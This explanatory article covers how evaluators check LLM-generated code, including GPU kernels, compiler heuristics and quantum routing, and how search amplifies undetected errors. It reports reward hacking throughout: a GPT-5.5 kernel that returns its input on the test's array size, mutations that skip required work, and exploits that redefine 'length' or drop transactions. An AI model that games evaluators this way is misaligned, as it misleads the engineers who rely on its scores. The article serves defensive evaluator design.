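# Validity checks and reward hacking when language models optimise code

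## How a language model optimises code against an evaluator

Language models can make existing software faster by trial and error. The model proposes a changed version of a program, a fixed piece of software called the evaluator runs it and returns a score, and the scores determine which versions go back to the model for further editing. Engineers use this method to speed up GPU kernels and to rewrite the decision rules inside compilers. A program can look fast because it skips part of its job, and if the evaluator doesn't detect this, the process will tend to keep the broken program and build on it.

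The *generator* is the language model, or an agent built on one, that proposes new code. A *candidate* is a proposed program, or a proposed version of a compiler or heuristic (a rule of thumb that a larger program uses to make choices). The *evaluator* is the fixed program that runs a candidate, checks its output and returns a score. The *baseline* is the existing implementation whose speed or cost the candidate has to beat.

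A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor that runs thousands of threads in parallel. Large neural networks call the same few kernels repeatedly, so small time savings in one of them add up. A reference implementation performs the same operation with plain, often slow code that engineers already trust. The evaluator runs the reference implementation and the candidate kernel on the same inputs and compares the results, allowing for rounding.

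### One turn of the loop

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, makes a good example because its core loop is only a few lines long. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a setup in which the user marks the blocks of code that the model may change and supplies a function that turns any candidate into one or more numbers. One turn then runs as follows:

1. The controller draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few others to serve as inspiration.
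2. It builds a prompt from their code, their scores and the instructions for the task.
3. The language model answers with a diff, meaning pieces of the existing code and the text that should replace them.
4. The controller applies the diff to the parent, which gives a new candidate.
5. The evaluator runs the candidate, and the database stores it with its scores.

In the paper's illustration, the task is to improve an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with an average score of 0.513 and the current one, with 0.624. The model replies that the network is too simple and writes a diff that adds layers and changes the optimiser. The change is then judged only by the score the evaluator returns.

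The database combines two older techniques, MAP-elites and island populations. MAP-elites keeps the best program of each of many different kinds, while island populations evolve separately for a while. Both preserve variety, so that one early success does not displace all the other programs. A program with a good score is still more likely to become a parent.

Google has sold AlphaEvolve as a general cloud service since July 9, 2026. Customers supply a seed program and an evaluator (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The service never runs the evaluator itself (Google Cloud, *Quantify the optimization target*), so whoever writes the evaluator is responsible for catching wrong code. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends three tiers of tests, which check whether the candidate runs,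 then whether it is correct, and only then how well it performs.

The service maximises every number it receives, so a user who wants low latency submits latency as a negative number. Short written remarks can accompany the scores and inform later proposals. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists a default budget of 100 candidates and a maximum of 100,000. The payments company Klarna, a customer quoted by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, used nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks.

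Most of those candidates are not ancestors of the winning program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four such systems. They traced each run's winning program back to the seed and found a median chain of only six steps on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. The winner is therefore the best-scoring program from a large pool, which matters a good deal when some of the scores are wrong.

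### Where the scores go

AlphaEvolve does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. The database stores what a run accumulates, and this reaches the model only through the prompt. *HarnessTTT* (2026) contrasts such methods, which revise an external artefact around a frozen model, with methods that change the weights. In reinforcement learning, which is one of the latter, the model writes many candidates and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

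*AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD's graphics processors, gives an example of such a score. A kernel gets 0.4 if it compiles and another 1.0 if it also matches the reference implementation. A speedup of *s* then adds 0.375 × (log₂ *s*)², up to a limit of 1.5. A correct kernel at twice the speed therefore scores 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.375 = 1.775, and one at four times the speed scores the maximum of 2.9.

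Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning need much the same evaluator, but a scoring error persists in different places. An evolutionary run stores the bad program in its database, and an engineer who finds it can delete it along with its descendants. In reinforcement learning, the error changes the model, which may then repeat the trick on new kernels. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) warns of this in kernel training, where models can drift towards invalid operations that appear fast but achieve nothing. Some systems combine both methods, such as EvoTune and TTT-Discover, which *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes as updating the model on solutions from the search while the search is still running.

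### Optimising a program, or something that makes decisions for one

Sometimes the candidate is itself the program someone wants to run. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit the compiler-generated code around FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step in language models. The edits made the kernel 32% faster. The evaluator compared every modification with the unmodified code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

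In other projects the candidate is a heuristic or part of a compiler, and it is judged by the output of the larger system that uses it. This can be much safer. AlphaEvolve also evolved a rule for Google's data centres that ranks machines for an incoming job. The scheduler first rules out every machine that cannot run the job, so even a bad ranking yields a legal assignment. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of protection in evolving the rule by which a compiler decides whether to inline a function, that is, to replace a call with the function's body. The compiler checks that inlining is legal before it consults the rule, so any rule that builds into the compiler gives correct output. When the model wrote whole heuristics without a separate tuner for the numerical settings, over 65% of the candidates were still invalid. These failures wasted many attempts but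 did not produce miscompiled programs.

Without such protection, every output needs its own check. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for shrinking the key-value cache, the memory in which a language model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. A candidate rule receives a budget and returns a list of positions to keep. For rules that choose token by token, the list must contain exactly the budgeted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the text. A rule can meet these conditions on a thousand inputs and fail on the next, so reading the code once or seeing one successful run is weak evidence that the rule will always meet them.

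Quantum compilers have the same problem, since they must place and route operations on hardware that allows only certain moves. *Qubrio* (2026) lets language models propose placements and routes but accepts each one only after deterministic verification and a simulation. An evaluator can verify compiled output by replaying it one operation at a time and keeping its own record of the state.

### Silent failures, hard gates and reward hacking

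A *validity check* tests whether an output obeys the rules of the task, separately from how good the output is. Some violations are easy to catch because the program crashes or fails to compile. A *silent failure* is a wrong or illegal output that raises no error and so receives an ordinary score.

In an experiment by Poudel and colleagues, a mutation deleted a short piece of code that cut a list down to its last *k* entries. The rule for choosing which cache positions to keep then returned all of them. Keeping the whole cache preserved accuracy, which was what the evaluator measured, so the score was artificially high. Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the requirements for a legal output and classing violations as invalid instead of poor.

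A *hard gate* is a rule that gives any invalid output a failing score, however well it performs. Suppose an evaluator without one gives one point for correctness and adds the speedup. A wrong program that runs five times as fast gets 5 points, and a correct one that runs 1.2 times as fast gets 2.2. With a hard gate, the wrong program fails and the correct one wins. Google Cloud recommends a hard gate for AlphaEvolve and calls it the primary defence against gaming. *MusaCoder* (2026) uses a similar rule in reinforcement learning, counting speed towards the reward only after a kernel has compiled, passed its correctness tests and avoided forbidden shortcuts. However, an invalid output can still get through a gate if the checks don't detect the problem.

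*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, calls it a frequent failure pattern in that work. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it.

To a human reader, the redefined list looks like cunning and the deleted code looks like a typo. A selection rule can't distinguish cunning from error because its only input is the score. If both programs score 5, they are equally eligible to become parents, and their descendants inherit the flaws. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever output earned the reward, whether or not the model planned it. This is why the definition of reward hacking doesn't mention intent, and why Poudel and colleagues could call their missing line reward hacking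 without accusing the model of cheating deliberately.

Intent matters when assessing the model. A model that occasionally makes a mistake poses a different risk from one that reads the scoring code and writes a program to exploit a flaw in it, particularly if someone plans to give that model less closely checked work. When repairing the evaluator, distinguishing between the two is mostly unhelpful and may do some harm. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads the code of each candidate that has passed evaluation and removes those that exploit the evaluator from the pool of parents. An agent that looked only for deliberate exploits could miss an innocent-looking bug that does the same damage.

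### How search amplifies rare errors

An evaluator that is wrong about one candidate in a hundred sounds fairly reliable. Suppose that 1% of candidates are invalid but undetected, and that each of these outscores every valid one. A single candidate is free of the problem with probability 0.99, and *N* independent candidates are all free of it with probability 0.99^*N*. If even one bad candidate turns up, it wins. The best of *N* is therefore invalid with probability

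P = 1 − 0.99^*N*

which is 63% at *N* = 100, the default budget of Google's service, and 99.3% at *N* = 500. The chance passes one half at the 69th candidate. The table gives the same calculation for better evaluators, with a last row about the size of Klarna's run.

| Candidates | 1% undetected | 0.1% undetected | 0.01% undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |
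| 6,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 45% |

To hold the risk at about 5% over 500 candidates, the evaluator can afford to miss roughly one invalid candidate in 10,000 proposals.

The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the highest-scoring program is accepted without further inspection and that invalid programs always outscore valid ones. The second assumption is plausible when a program is invalid because it skips work, but false for many ordinary bugs, since many incorrect programs are also slow. If only half of the undetected invalid programs outscore every valid candidate, the figure at *N* = 100 falls from 63% to 39%.

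Independence is the weakest assumption, because candidates in an evolutionary run descend from one another. Suppose all the errors fall in one run out of ten, at a rate of 10% within that run. The average error rate is still 1%, but a run of 100 candidates now has only about a 10% chance of an invalid winner, although one is almost certain in the run that contains the errors.

A checker's passes are also less reliable on tasks where the generator rarely succeeds. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, calculates the chance that an answer is wrong given that it passed the checker as the share of wrong answers times the rate at which the checker passes them, divided by the overall pass rate. If the checker passes 0.5% of wrong answers and 1% of the model's attempts pass, about half of the passes are false. On an easy task, very few of the same checker's passes would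 be false.

Errors can also come from noise in the evaluator, such as an unsteady timer or randomly chosen test inputs. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an invalid candidate with three independent chances to pass, each with probability 1/4. It passes at least once with probability 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or about 58%. Repetition can correct this kind of error if the evaluator takes a majority vote instead of accepting any single pass. By the paper's bound, if each trial wrongly passes an invalid candidate at most a third of the time, a majority vote over 167 fresh trials per decision keeps the total risk over 500 decisions below 5%. Repetition does not help when a deterministic evaluator lacks the right check, because every trial returns the same wrong answer.

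*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole process with real logs. In one task, three evolutionary methods made 8,000 proposals each for scheduling 300 database transactions with the highest throughput. The best program from one method, AdaEvolve, scored five times the baseline but placed only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst single run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level. In all forty runs of another method, EvoX, the winning program placed every transaction. A uniform error rate of 1% could hardly produce this pattern over 8,000 proposals, so the errors seem to cluster, as one would expect if programs inherit them from a common parent. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and gave credit only for complete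 schedules, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling with the same number of tokens fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

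## Checking a compiled output by replaying it

A schedule with only 3 of its 300 transactions could score well because the evaluator did not check that all of them were present. Quantum compilers can fail in the same way, since leaving out a gate can improve the compiled program's score. An evaluator can catch this by replaying the output and checking that it follows the hardware's rules and matches the original program.

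### Qubit routing

A quantum program, or circuit, is a list of gates that act on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The example below uses only the CX, or controlled-NOT, gate. CX(a,b) flips qubit b if qubit a is 1 and otherwise does nothing.

On many quantum computers, a two-qubit gate works only between physical qubits that the hardware connects. The programmer usually ignores this and writes gates for logical qubits with names such as a, b and c. The compiler then chooses a layout, which assigns each logical qubit to a physical one. If a gate's two logical qubits are on physical qubits that aren't connected, the compiler inserts SWAP gates to move them onto connected ones. Each SWAP exchanges the contents of two connected physical qubits. Choosing these SWAPs is called qubit routing.

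A SWAP doesn't advance the computation itself, and it typically takes three CX gates. Every two-qubit gate adds noise, so a router that inserts fewer SWAPs is generally better. Finding the best layout and routing is NP-hard in general, so compilers use heuristics, which a language model can try to improve.

Suppose four physical qubits form a line, 0-1-2-3, and hold a, b, c and d in that order. The program is CX(a,b), CX(a,c), CX(c,d). The first gate can run immediately, but the second can't, because a is on qubit 0 and c is on qubit 2, which aren't adjacent.

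The quantum platform in *Qyantram* (2026) would handle this with SABRE, a common routing heuristic. SABRE runs every gate whose predecessors have finished and whose qubits are neighbours. When it gets stuck, it lists the SWAPs that would move a qubit some blocked gate is waiting for. It scores each SWAP by the average distance that would then separate the qubits of the blocked gates, plus half the average distance for the gates coming up next. The lowest score wins. (The formula also has a small correction factor, which is equal for all three SWAPs here.)

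| SWAP | Distance from a to c | Distance from c to d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| (1,2) | 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 |
| (2,3) | 3 | 1 | 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 |

A language model that edits only this formula can waste SWAPs or trap the router in a cycle, but it can't produce an illegal circuit as long as the surrounding loop still decides which gates may run. If the model rewrites the whole router, a legal circuit is no longer guaranteed, so the evaluator must check the compiled circuit.

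### The replay algorithm

The evaluator needs the source circuit, the list of connected pairs and the compiled output. The output consists of a declared starting layout and a sequence of operations on physical qubits. The replay then goes as follows:

1. Check that the declared layout gives every logical qubit a physical qubit of its own, and copy it into the evaluator's map.
2. Take the next operation. If it acts on two physical qubits that are not connected, reject the output.
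3. If the operation is a SWAP, exchange the two entries in the map and add one to the SWAP count.
4. If it is any other gate, use the map to translate its physical qubits into logical ones. Add the gate to a list for each logical qubit it touches, including any parameters and which qubit is the control.
5. After the last operation, make the same lists from the source circuit. Reject the output if any list differs.
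6. Return the SWAP count as the score, together with the final map.

The evaluator never uses the compiler's own SWAP count. If the source circuit already contains SWAP gates, the evaluator also needs a way to tell them from the ones the router added, such as rewriting them as CX gates before routing.

The router in the example chose SWAP(0,1), and its output replays like this:

| Operation | Connected? | Contents of 0, 1, 2, 3 afterwards | Logical gate |
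|---|---|---|---|
| CX(0,1) | yes | a, b, c, d | CX(a,b) |
| SWAP(0,1) | yes | b, a, c, d | none |
| CX(1,2) | yes | b, a, c, d | CX(a,c) |
| CX(2,3) | yes | b, a, c, d | CX(c,d) |

The list for a contains CX(a,b) and then CX(a,c). The list for c contains CX(a,c) and then CX(c,d). The lists for b and d contain one gate each. All four lists match the source, so the output is valid and scores 1.

With SWAP(1,2), the line would hold a, c, b, d. CX(a,c) could then run on qubits 0 and 1, but c and d would be on qubits 1 and 3, which are not adjacent. The router would need a second SWAP, either on (2,3) or on (1,2) again, and the valid output would score 2.

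Now take two outputs that contain no SWAPs and would therefore beat both of these if the evaluator accepted them.

The first is CX(0,1), CX(0,2), CX(2,3), which is the source program with physical qubit names. The replay rejects it at CX(0,2) because the hardware doesn't connect those qubits. A simulation that ignored the wiring would accept it, since the circuit computes the right result.

The other is CX(0,1), CX(2,3), which drops CX(a,c). Both of its gates act on connected pairs, so an evaluator that checked only connectivity would accept it and give it a perfect score. Comparing the lists catches the omission, because a has one gate where the source has two. The two programs give different results whenever a starts as 1. For example, if the other qubits start as 0, the source program ends with all four qubits at 1, while the shortened one leaves c and d at 0. The programs agree when a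 starts as 0, so tests that used only such inputs would miss the error.

A search guided only by connectivity and SWAP count would rank the shortened program above the correct one, and it would rank an empty program just as high.

A score of 0 can be legitimate if the compiler may choose the starting layout, so the evaluator has to know whether the layout is fixed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit compilation in the quspect quantum SDK* that, with a fixed layout, a gate between qubits at distance *d* needs at least *d* − 1 SWAPs. Here a and c start at distance 2, so with a fixed layout a score of 0 has to be an error. If the compiler may choose the layout, it can start with the order b, a, c, d and run all three gates without any SWAPs.

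### Why matching lists preserve the computation

The first logical gate in the output comes first in the list of every qubit it touches. If these lists match those of the source circuit, no earlier source gate touches those qubits. Gates that share no qubits can change places without affecting the result, so this gate can move to the front of the source circuit. It can then be removed from both circuits, and the same argument applies to the next gate. Repeating this until both circuits are empty puts the source gates into the order of the output.

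The SWAPs only move data. At every point, the machine holds the state that the reordered source program would have produced, with the qubits permuted according to the map. In the valid output above, physical qubit 0 ends up holding b and qubit 1 ends up holding a, so anyone who measures them must use the final map to read the answer. If the compiler declares its own final layout, the evaluator should compare it with the map.

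This argument holds for every quantum state the program could receive, so the evaluator needs no test inputs. Replaying also takes little compute. For 50 qubits, a replay tracks 50 positions and does a small amount of work for each operation, while a general simulation tracks 2^50 numbers, or about 10^15.

The comparison also rejects some correct programs. For example, CX(a,b) and CX(a,c) both use a only as a control, so exchanging them would not change the computation, but it would change the list for a. Whoever writes the evaluator has to decide which reorderings the task allows and tell the generator, or the evaluator may needlessly reject a good idea.

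### Replay in working evaluators

Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, gave coding agents a routing task. The program simulates a physical system and consists of two-qubit terms, each of which must act once, in any order. The hardware is a square grid of up to 8 × 8 qubits.

Their verifier replays each solution and checks that the starting layout is one-to-one, that SWAPs lie on grid edges, and that SWAPs in the same layer share no qubits. The two qubits of a term must be neighbours when the term acts, and every term must appear exactly once. This last rule serves the same purpose as the list comparison and catches both dropped and repeated terms. The scorer counts the SWAPs itself. It also computes the circuit's depth, roughly its number of time steps, from the gates, ignoring how the program grouped them, so two ways of writing the same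 circuit get the same depth.

On the largest grid, the best program used 73% fewer SWAPs than a standard construction that always uses 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016. This is limited evidence of the agents' ability, because the standard construction ignores which pairs interact, and Crichigno and Flammia had already found that a simple greedy rule beats it. Circuit depth, which was not part of the objective, got worse.

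They also derived a minimum number of SWAPs, which can be used to check the evaluator. A SWAP on a grid moves two qubits, and each gains at most three new neighbours, so one SWAP brings at most six new pairs together. The 8 × 8 grid has 112 connections, so a program with *m* terms needs at least (*m* − 112)/6 SWAPs. If half of all pairs interact, *m* is 1,008 and the minimum is 150. Any lower score would prove that the evaluator had accepted an invalid solution.

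In a related task, a circuit had to apply the right phases (a quantum property that a direct measurement does not reveal) and leave the bits in the right final arrangement. The first draft of the verifier compared only the phases, so a circuit that never undid its intermediate steps would have passed at half the cost. Crichigno and Flammia found the mistake by testing the verifier on a deliberately broken circuit before they recorded any scores.

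Replay also supports a much larger claim in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), in which language-model agents wrote routers for the 26 circuits of the original SABRE benchmark, on a map of a 20-qubit IBM device. Counting each SWAP as three gates, SABRE added 68,559 gates and the new routers added 12,087 (4,029 SWAPs). An exact replay of every routing confirmed that the circuits are legal. Replay can't establish that the comparison is fair, and Ganesan doesn't claim that it is. The new routers took from minutes to an hour of processor time per circuit, whereas standard routers usually take seconds to minutes.

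A compiler that rewrites gates as well as moving qubits needs another method. The quspect compiler of Xu and colleagues merges SWAPs into neighbouring gates and then rebuilds whole regions of the circuit, so the source gates no longer exist separately for comparison. When quspect computes a rewrite numerically, it checks that the old and new gates have the same effect within a small tolerance.

Such rewriting also makes the SWAP count a less reliable score. In 94 of 150 small routing problems, the routing with the fewest SWAPs had more two-qubit gates after merging than the routing from an earlier version of the compiler, even though that version used 18% more SWAPs overall. A search that minimised SWAPs for this compiler would often choose the worse circuit, even though every output would be valid. The search should instead score each circuit by the number of two-qubit gates that remain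 at the end.

### Machines that move their qubits

In some quantum computers, qubits have no fixed neighbours because the machine moves them together. The evaluator can still replay the output, but the record and rules are different.

In a trapped-ion computer, each qubit is an ion held in one segment of a chip. In *Efficient LLM-Generated Shuttling Compilers for Complex Trapped-Ion Architectures*, Kreppel, Salkhordeh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write compilers that schedule the ions' movements. A segment holds at most two ions, and their order matters. A gate can run only in a special gate segment, which must hold exactly the ions the gate acts on. Splitting a pair, bringing two ions together and reversing their order can also happen only there, and never while a gate is running. To replay a schedule under these rules, an evaluator has to track the ordered contents of every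 segment.

The compiler may choose any gate whose predecessors on each of its qubits have already run, which is the same freedom that the list comparison allows. A schedule is scored by its number of timesteps. The generated compilers needed up to 72% fewer timesteps than hand-written compilers on a linear chip, and up to 43% fewer on a chip with junctions. Every schedule behind these figures passed a validation function that the model was not allowed to change. That function is in the same Python file that the model edits, and the model is instructed in the prompt to work only on two other functions.

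Neutral-atom computers hold their qubits in a grid of light traps and use a second, movable grid to carry several atoms at once. *Qubrio* checks that no two atoms share a trap and that the two atoms of each gate are within a set distance. All other pairs must be farther apart, because atoms that are too close disturb each other. The line of four qubits has no such rule, because idle neighbours there are harmless.

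When atoms move, the rows and columns of the movable grid can spread out or close up, but they can't cross. Suppose one atom is in column 1 and another in column 2, and a single move takes the first to column 3 while the second stays in column 2. Both the old and the new positions are valid on their own, so the evaluator has to check each change of position as well as each position to catch the violation. *Qubrio*'s verifier records the step and the pair of atoms involved, which are already available during a replay.

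### Checking every candidate or only the winner

Replaying a routing is so quick that there is little reason to postpone it. Chip design has slower checks, which some projects leave until the end.

In *GR-Evolve*, Jafri and Chhabria (2026) had a language model edit the source code of global routers, programs that plan the approximate paths of a chip's wires. The aim was to shorten the exact wires that a separate detailed router produces from each plan. To be usable, the result must pass a design-rule check, which looks for geometry that the factory can't make, and a layout-versus-schematic check, which confirms that the wires match the connections in the circuit diagram. Jafri and Chhabria ran both checks only after choosing the final router for each chip.

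Their reasons are that design rules are a constraint, not something to optimise, and that all the selected routers turned out to have no violations, so counting violations would not have guided the search. As for the other check, they say the list of required connections never changes, and the chip-design software would detect any planned routes that did not match it.

The point about clean results is weaker than it looks, because Jafri and Chhabria could know the results were clean only after the search had finished. They also report that some runs had several failed iterations, caused by detailed-routing errors or design-rule violations, so the search did produce invalid candidates. The final check shows that the selected routers work on their chips, but it doesn't show how much of the search went into unusable versions.

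A rough calculation shows when it is worth checking every candidate. *GR-Evolve* allows up to 75 iterations, and each takes from a few minutes to an hour. If each takes an hour and a full validity check takes five minutes, checking every candidate adds 6.25 hours. Now suppose that the model makes an invalid change at iteration 20 that improves the score. *GR-Evolve* accumulates edits in a single copy of the code, so the next 55 iterations may all build on the mistake. A final check would then reject the result, and 55 hours of work would be lost. On these numbers, checking every candidate saves time on average if the chance of such a mistake is above about 11%.

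The real overhead may be even lower, because every iteration already runs the detailed router. Jafri and Chhabria took the final violation count from the logs, and reading the logs at each iteration would probably have taken almost no extra compute.

Ganesan checked every candidate in a chip project. Agents redesigned a small circuit for multiplying matrices, and each version went through the complete design process, which took 10 to 12 minutes on eight processor cores. Each version had to give exactly the right numbers both before and after layout, meet its timing limits, stay within an area limit and have no design-rule violations. Failing any of these checks meant a score of zero. The energy per operation still fell by 77.7%. The threat of a zero also affected what the agents submitted. One agent held back a version that was 1.6% better because its timing margin was only 0.197 picoseconds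 and it might have failed the final private test.

As a compromise, the evaluator can run the quick checks on every candidate and the slow ones only on a candidate that would set a new record. If 75 scores arrived in random order, about five would be records, so the evaluator would run about five slow checks instead of 75. A search that improves steadily will set more records. This works only if the search builds solely on record-holders, since otherwise a candidate that hasn't passed the slow checks can become a parent.

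### The ECDSA.Fail contest

Replaying a routing needs no test data because the replay tracks positions, not values. But when a candidate may be any circuit that computes a certain function, there is no source gate list to compare it with, so the evaluator in the ECDSA.Fail contest runs actual values through each circuit.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which opened to the public in May 2026. More than a hundred people and their AI agents tried to shrink a quantum circuit that adds two points on an elliptic curve. Bitcoin and Ethereum use this curve for signatures, which a large quantum computer could break by repeating such additions. The circuit's size therefore affects estimates of when that will become possible.

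The score is the largest number of qubits in use at once multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates executed. A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and is expensive on an error-corrected machine. Lower scores are better. The validator runs each circuit on 9,024 test inputs and checks three things:

- The output is the correct sum of the two points.
- Every scratch qubit has returned to zero. Leftover data would stay linked to the result and spoil later steps.
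- No stray phase remains. Ordinary tests of inputs and outputs can't detect one, but it would ruin the interference that the larger algorithm depends on.

The starting circuit used 2,715 qubits and 3,960,753 Toffoli gates, for a score of 10.75 billion. By July 26, the best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 Toffoli gates. Its score of 1.496 billion was 86.1% lower.

This circuit passed all 9,024 tests but failed on 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs. The contest tolerates small errors, and earlier published circuits also had them. But a circuit that fails at this rate has only a (1 − 0.00192)^9024 chance, or about one in 34 million, of passing 9,024 random tests. It could pass because the test inputs depend on a hash of the submitted circuit. Participants can write the same circuit in many equivalent ways, each with different test inputs, and look for a version whose inputs happen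 to trigger no errors.

Long and colleagues discuss this and calculate that it can't hide large errors. At an error rate of 1%, a participant would need more than 2^128 attempts on average to pass. The contest format allows 2^48 variants, enough by the same formula to hide an error rate of up to about 0.37%. Passing the validator is therefore good evidence that a circuit is nearly always right, but not that it always is.

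The errors hardly change the result for a single addition. If a failed addition could be rerun, the expected cost would be 1.499 billion instead of 1.496 billion. But a full attack needs about 28 additions, so the chance of at least one error could reach 28 × 0.192%, or about 5.4%. When Long and colleagues adjusted the contest's history in this way, some of the apparent improvements shrank or turned into losses. The score had rewarded small losses of accuracy because it did not penalise those too small for the validator to detect.

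### One output or the whole compiler

A successful replay proves that one compiled output is a correct version of its source circuit for every possible quantum state. The compiler that produced it may still fail on other circuits.

Kreppel and colleagues tested their compilers on a library of 153 circuits and on seven further families with up to 50 qubits. If the 153 circuits were a random sample of those to be compiled in future, passing on all of them would put the failure rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. Benchmarks are rarely a random sample, and the compiler's author has often seen them. A proof about the compiler's code could cover all inputs, but someone would have to write a new proof each time the generator changed the code.

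For many purposes, it is simpler to keep the validator after the search has ended. Kreppel and colleagues make the validation function the last stage of the compiler, where it checks each schedule before writing it out. A bug may leave a user without a schedule, and the user could then fall back on an older compiler, but the faulty schedule doesn't reach the machine unnoticed. The check doesn't ensure good performance, since a router can be valid on every circuit but fast only on those it was tuned for.

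These checks work only if the evaluator is correct. Its parser must read the same program that the hardware will run, its simulator must follow the real rules, and its counter must include everything that should affect the score. One part can catch an error that another misses. If a router writes a SWAP as three CX gates, a counter that searches for the word "SWAP" finds nothing. The full replay still rejects the output, because comparing it with the source shows three extra gates in the lists for the two qubits. Without that comparison, the evaluator would report zero SWAPs.

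Even serious projects can get replay checks wrong. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* showed that a published circuit simulator, since patched, could misreport the resources a circuit used.

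## Checking code by tests and by proof

An evaluator can replay a routing because the compiled output contains the same gates as the source program. But a GPU kernel may add numbers in a different order from its reference implementation, merge several operations into one or use a different formula, so the evaluator has to compare their results. The kernel should agree with the reference on every input, but the evaluator has time to try only some of them.

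### How often random tests miss an error

Suppose a candidate gives a wrong result on a fraction *q* of inputs. One random input misses the error with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability

P(miss) = (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Share of inputs with a wrong result | 5 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
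| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

If an error affects a fraction *q* of inputs, it takes about 3/*q* random tests to reduce the probability of missing it to 5%, so an error on 1% of inputs needs about 300 tests. Evaluators often run far fewer. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, attribute the high correctness rates of kernel-writing systems to a single loose test on a few random inputs.

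A few tests can still catch many errors, because a kernel's input is usually an array of thousands or millions of numbers, and a simple arithmetic mistake gives wrong results for many of them at once. The errors that go undetected tend to appear only with a rare value or a kind of array that the tests never produce.

To find bugs that only rare values trigger, an evaluator can favour inputs that are more likely to cause trouble. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) draws only a third of the constants in some test programs purely at random and takes the rest from a list of awkward values, such as the most extreme numbers and powers of two plus or minus one. Suppose a bug appears for only one 64-bit constant. A uniform random draw hits it with probability 2^−64, which in practice means never. If the constant is on a list of 50,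 each draw with this mix hits it with probability 2/3 × 1/50, or 1.3%, and 300 draws miss it less than 2% of the time.

The formula is falsely reassuring when a candidate fits the test distribution, because *q* is the error rate only on inputs that the tests can produce. If the error never occurs on those inputs, *q* is zero and the tests will miss it however many the evaluator runs. A careless programmer can introduce such an error by accident, but a search for speed favours it, because skipping the work for inputs that the tests never produce saves time and loses no points.

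### The kernel that returned its input

KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which a language model must write a faster GPU kernel for code in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. In one problem, the model must write a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard test fills the input array with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the prompt includes the code that generates them.

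*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel written by GPT-5.5 that returns its input unchanged if the array has the same dimensions as the test's, 4,096 by 393,216, and otherwise runs a genuine ReLU. The kernel passed and scored a speedup of 374 times, the highest in the benchmark. Each test array holds 1.6 billion numbers, but none is negative, and ReLU changes only negative numbers, so testing more arrays of the same kind would not have exposed the shortcut. Testing arrays of other sizes would not have exposed it either, because they trigger the genuine ReLU.

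Zhang and colleagues added a hidden test suite that runs each kernel on four versions of its inputs and marks it incorrect if it fails on any of them:

| Inputs | Errors they can expose |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Basic mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the size of the numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow, and division by very small numbers |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

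The last version catches the ReLU shortcut because the correct output is now zero everywhere, while the kernel returns negative numbers. It also caught the most failures overall.

Rescaling the inputs caught honest mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is mathematically correct, but it can lose precision by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers. For example, the values 1,000.1 and 999.9 have a variance of 0.01. The average of their squares is 1,000,000.01, but single-precision numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so the computer rounds it to 1,000,000 and gets a variance of zero. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when they were tripled.

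On 29 of the 250 problems (11.6%), at least one of seven language models produced a kernel that passed the standard test and failed a hidden one. The share rises to 14% with six more problems where both the hidden tests and a correction to the speed baseline affected the result. Both figures pool all seven models, so the rate for any one model is lower. Of the 29 problems, 26 involve a single operation, where a shortcut is easiest to find.

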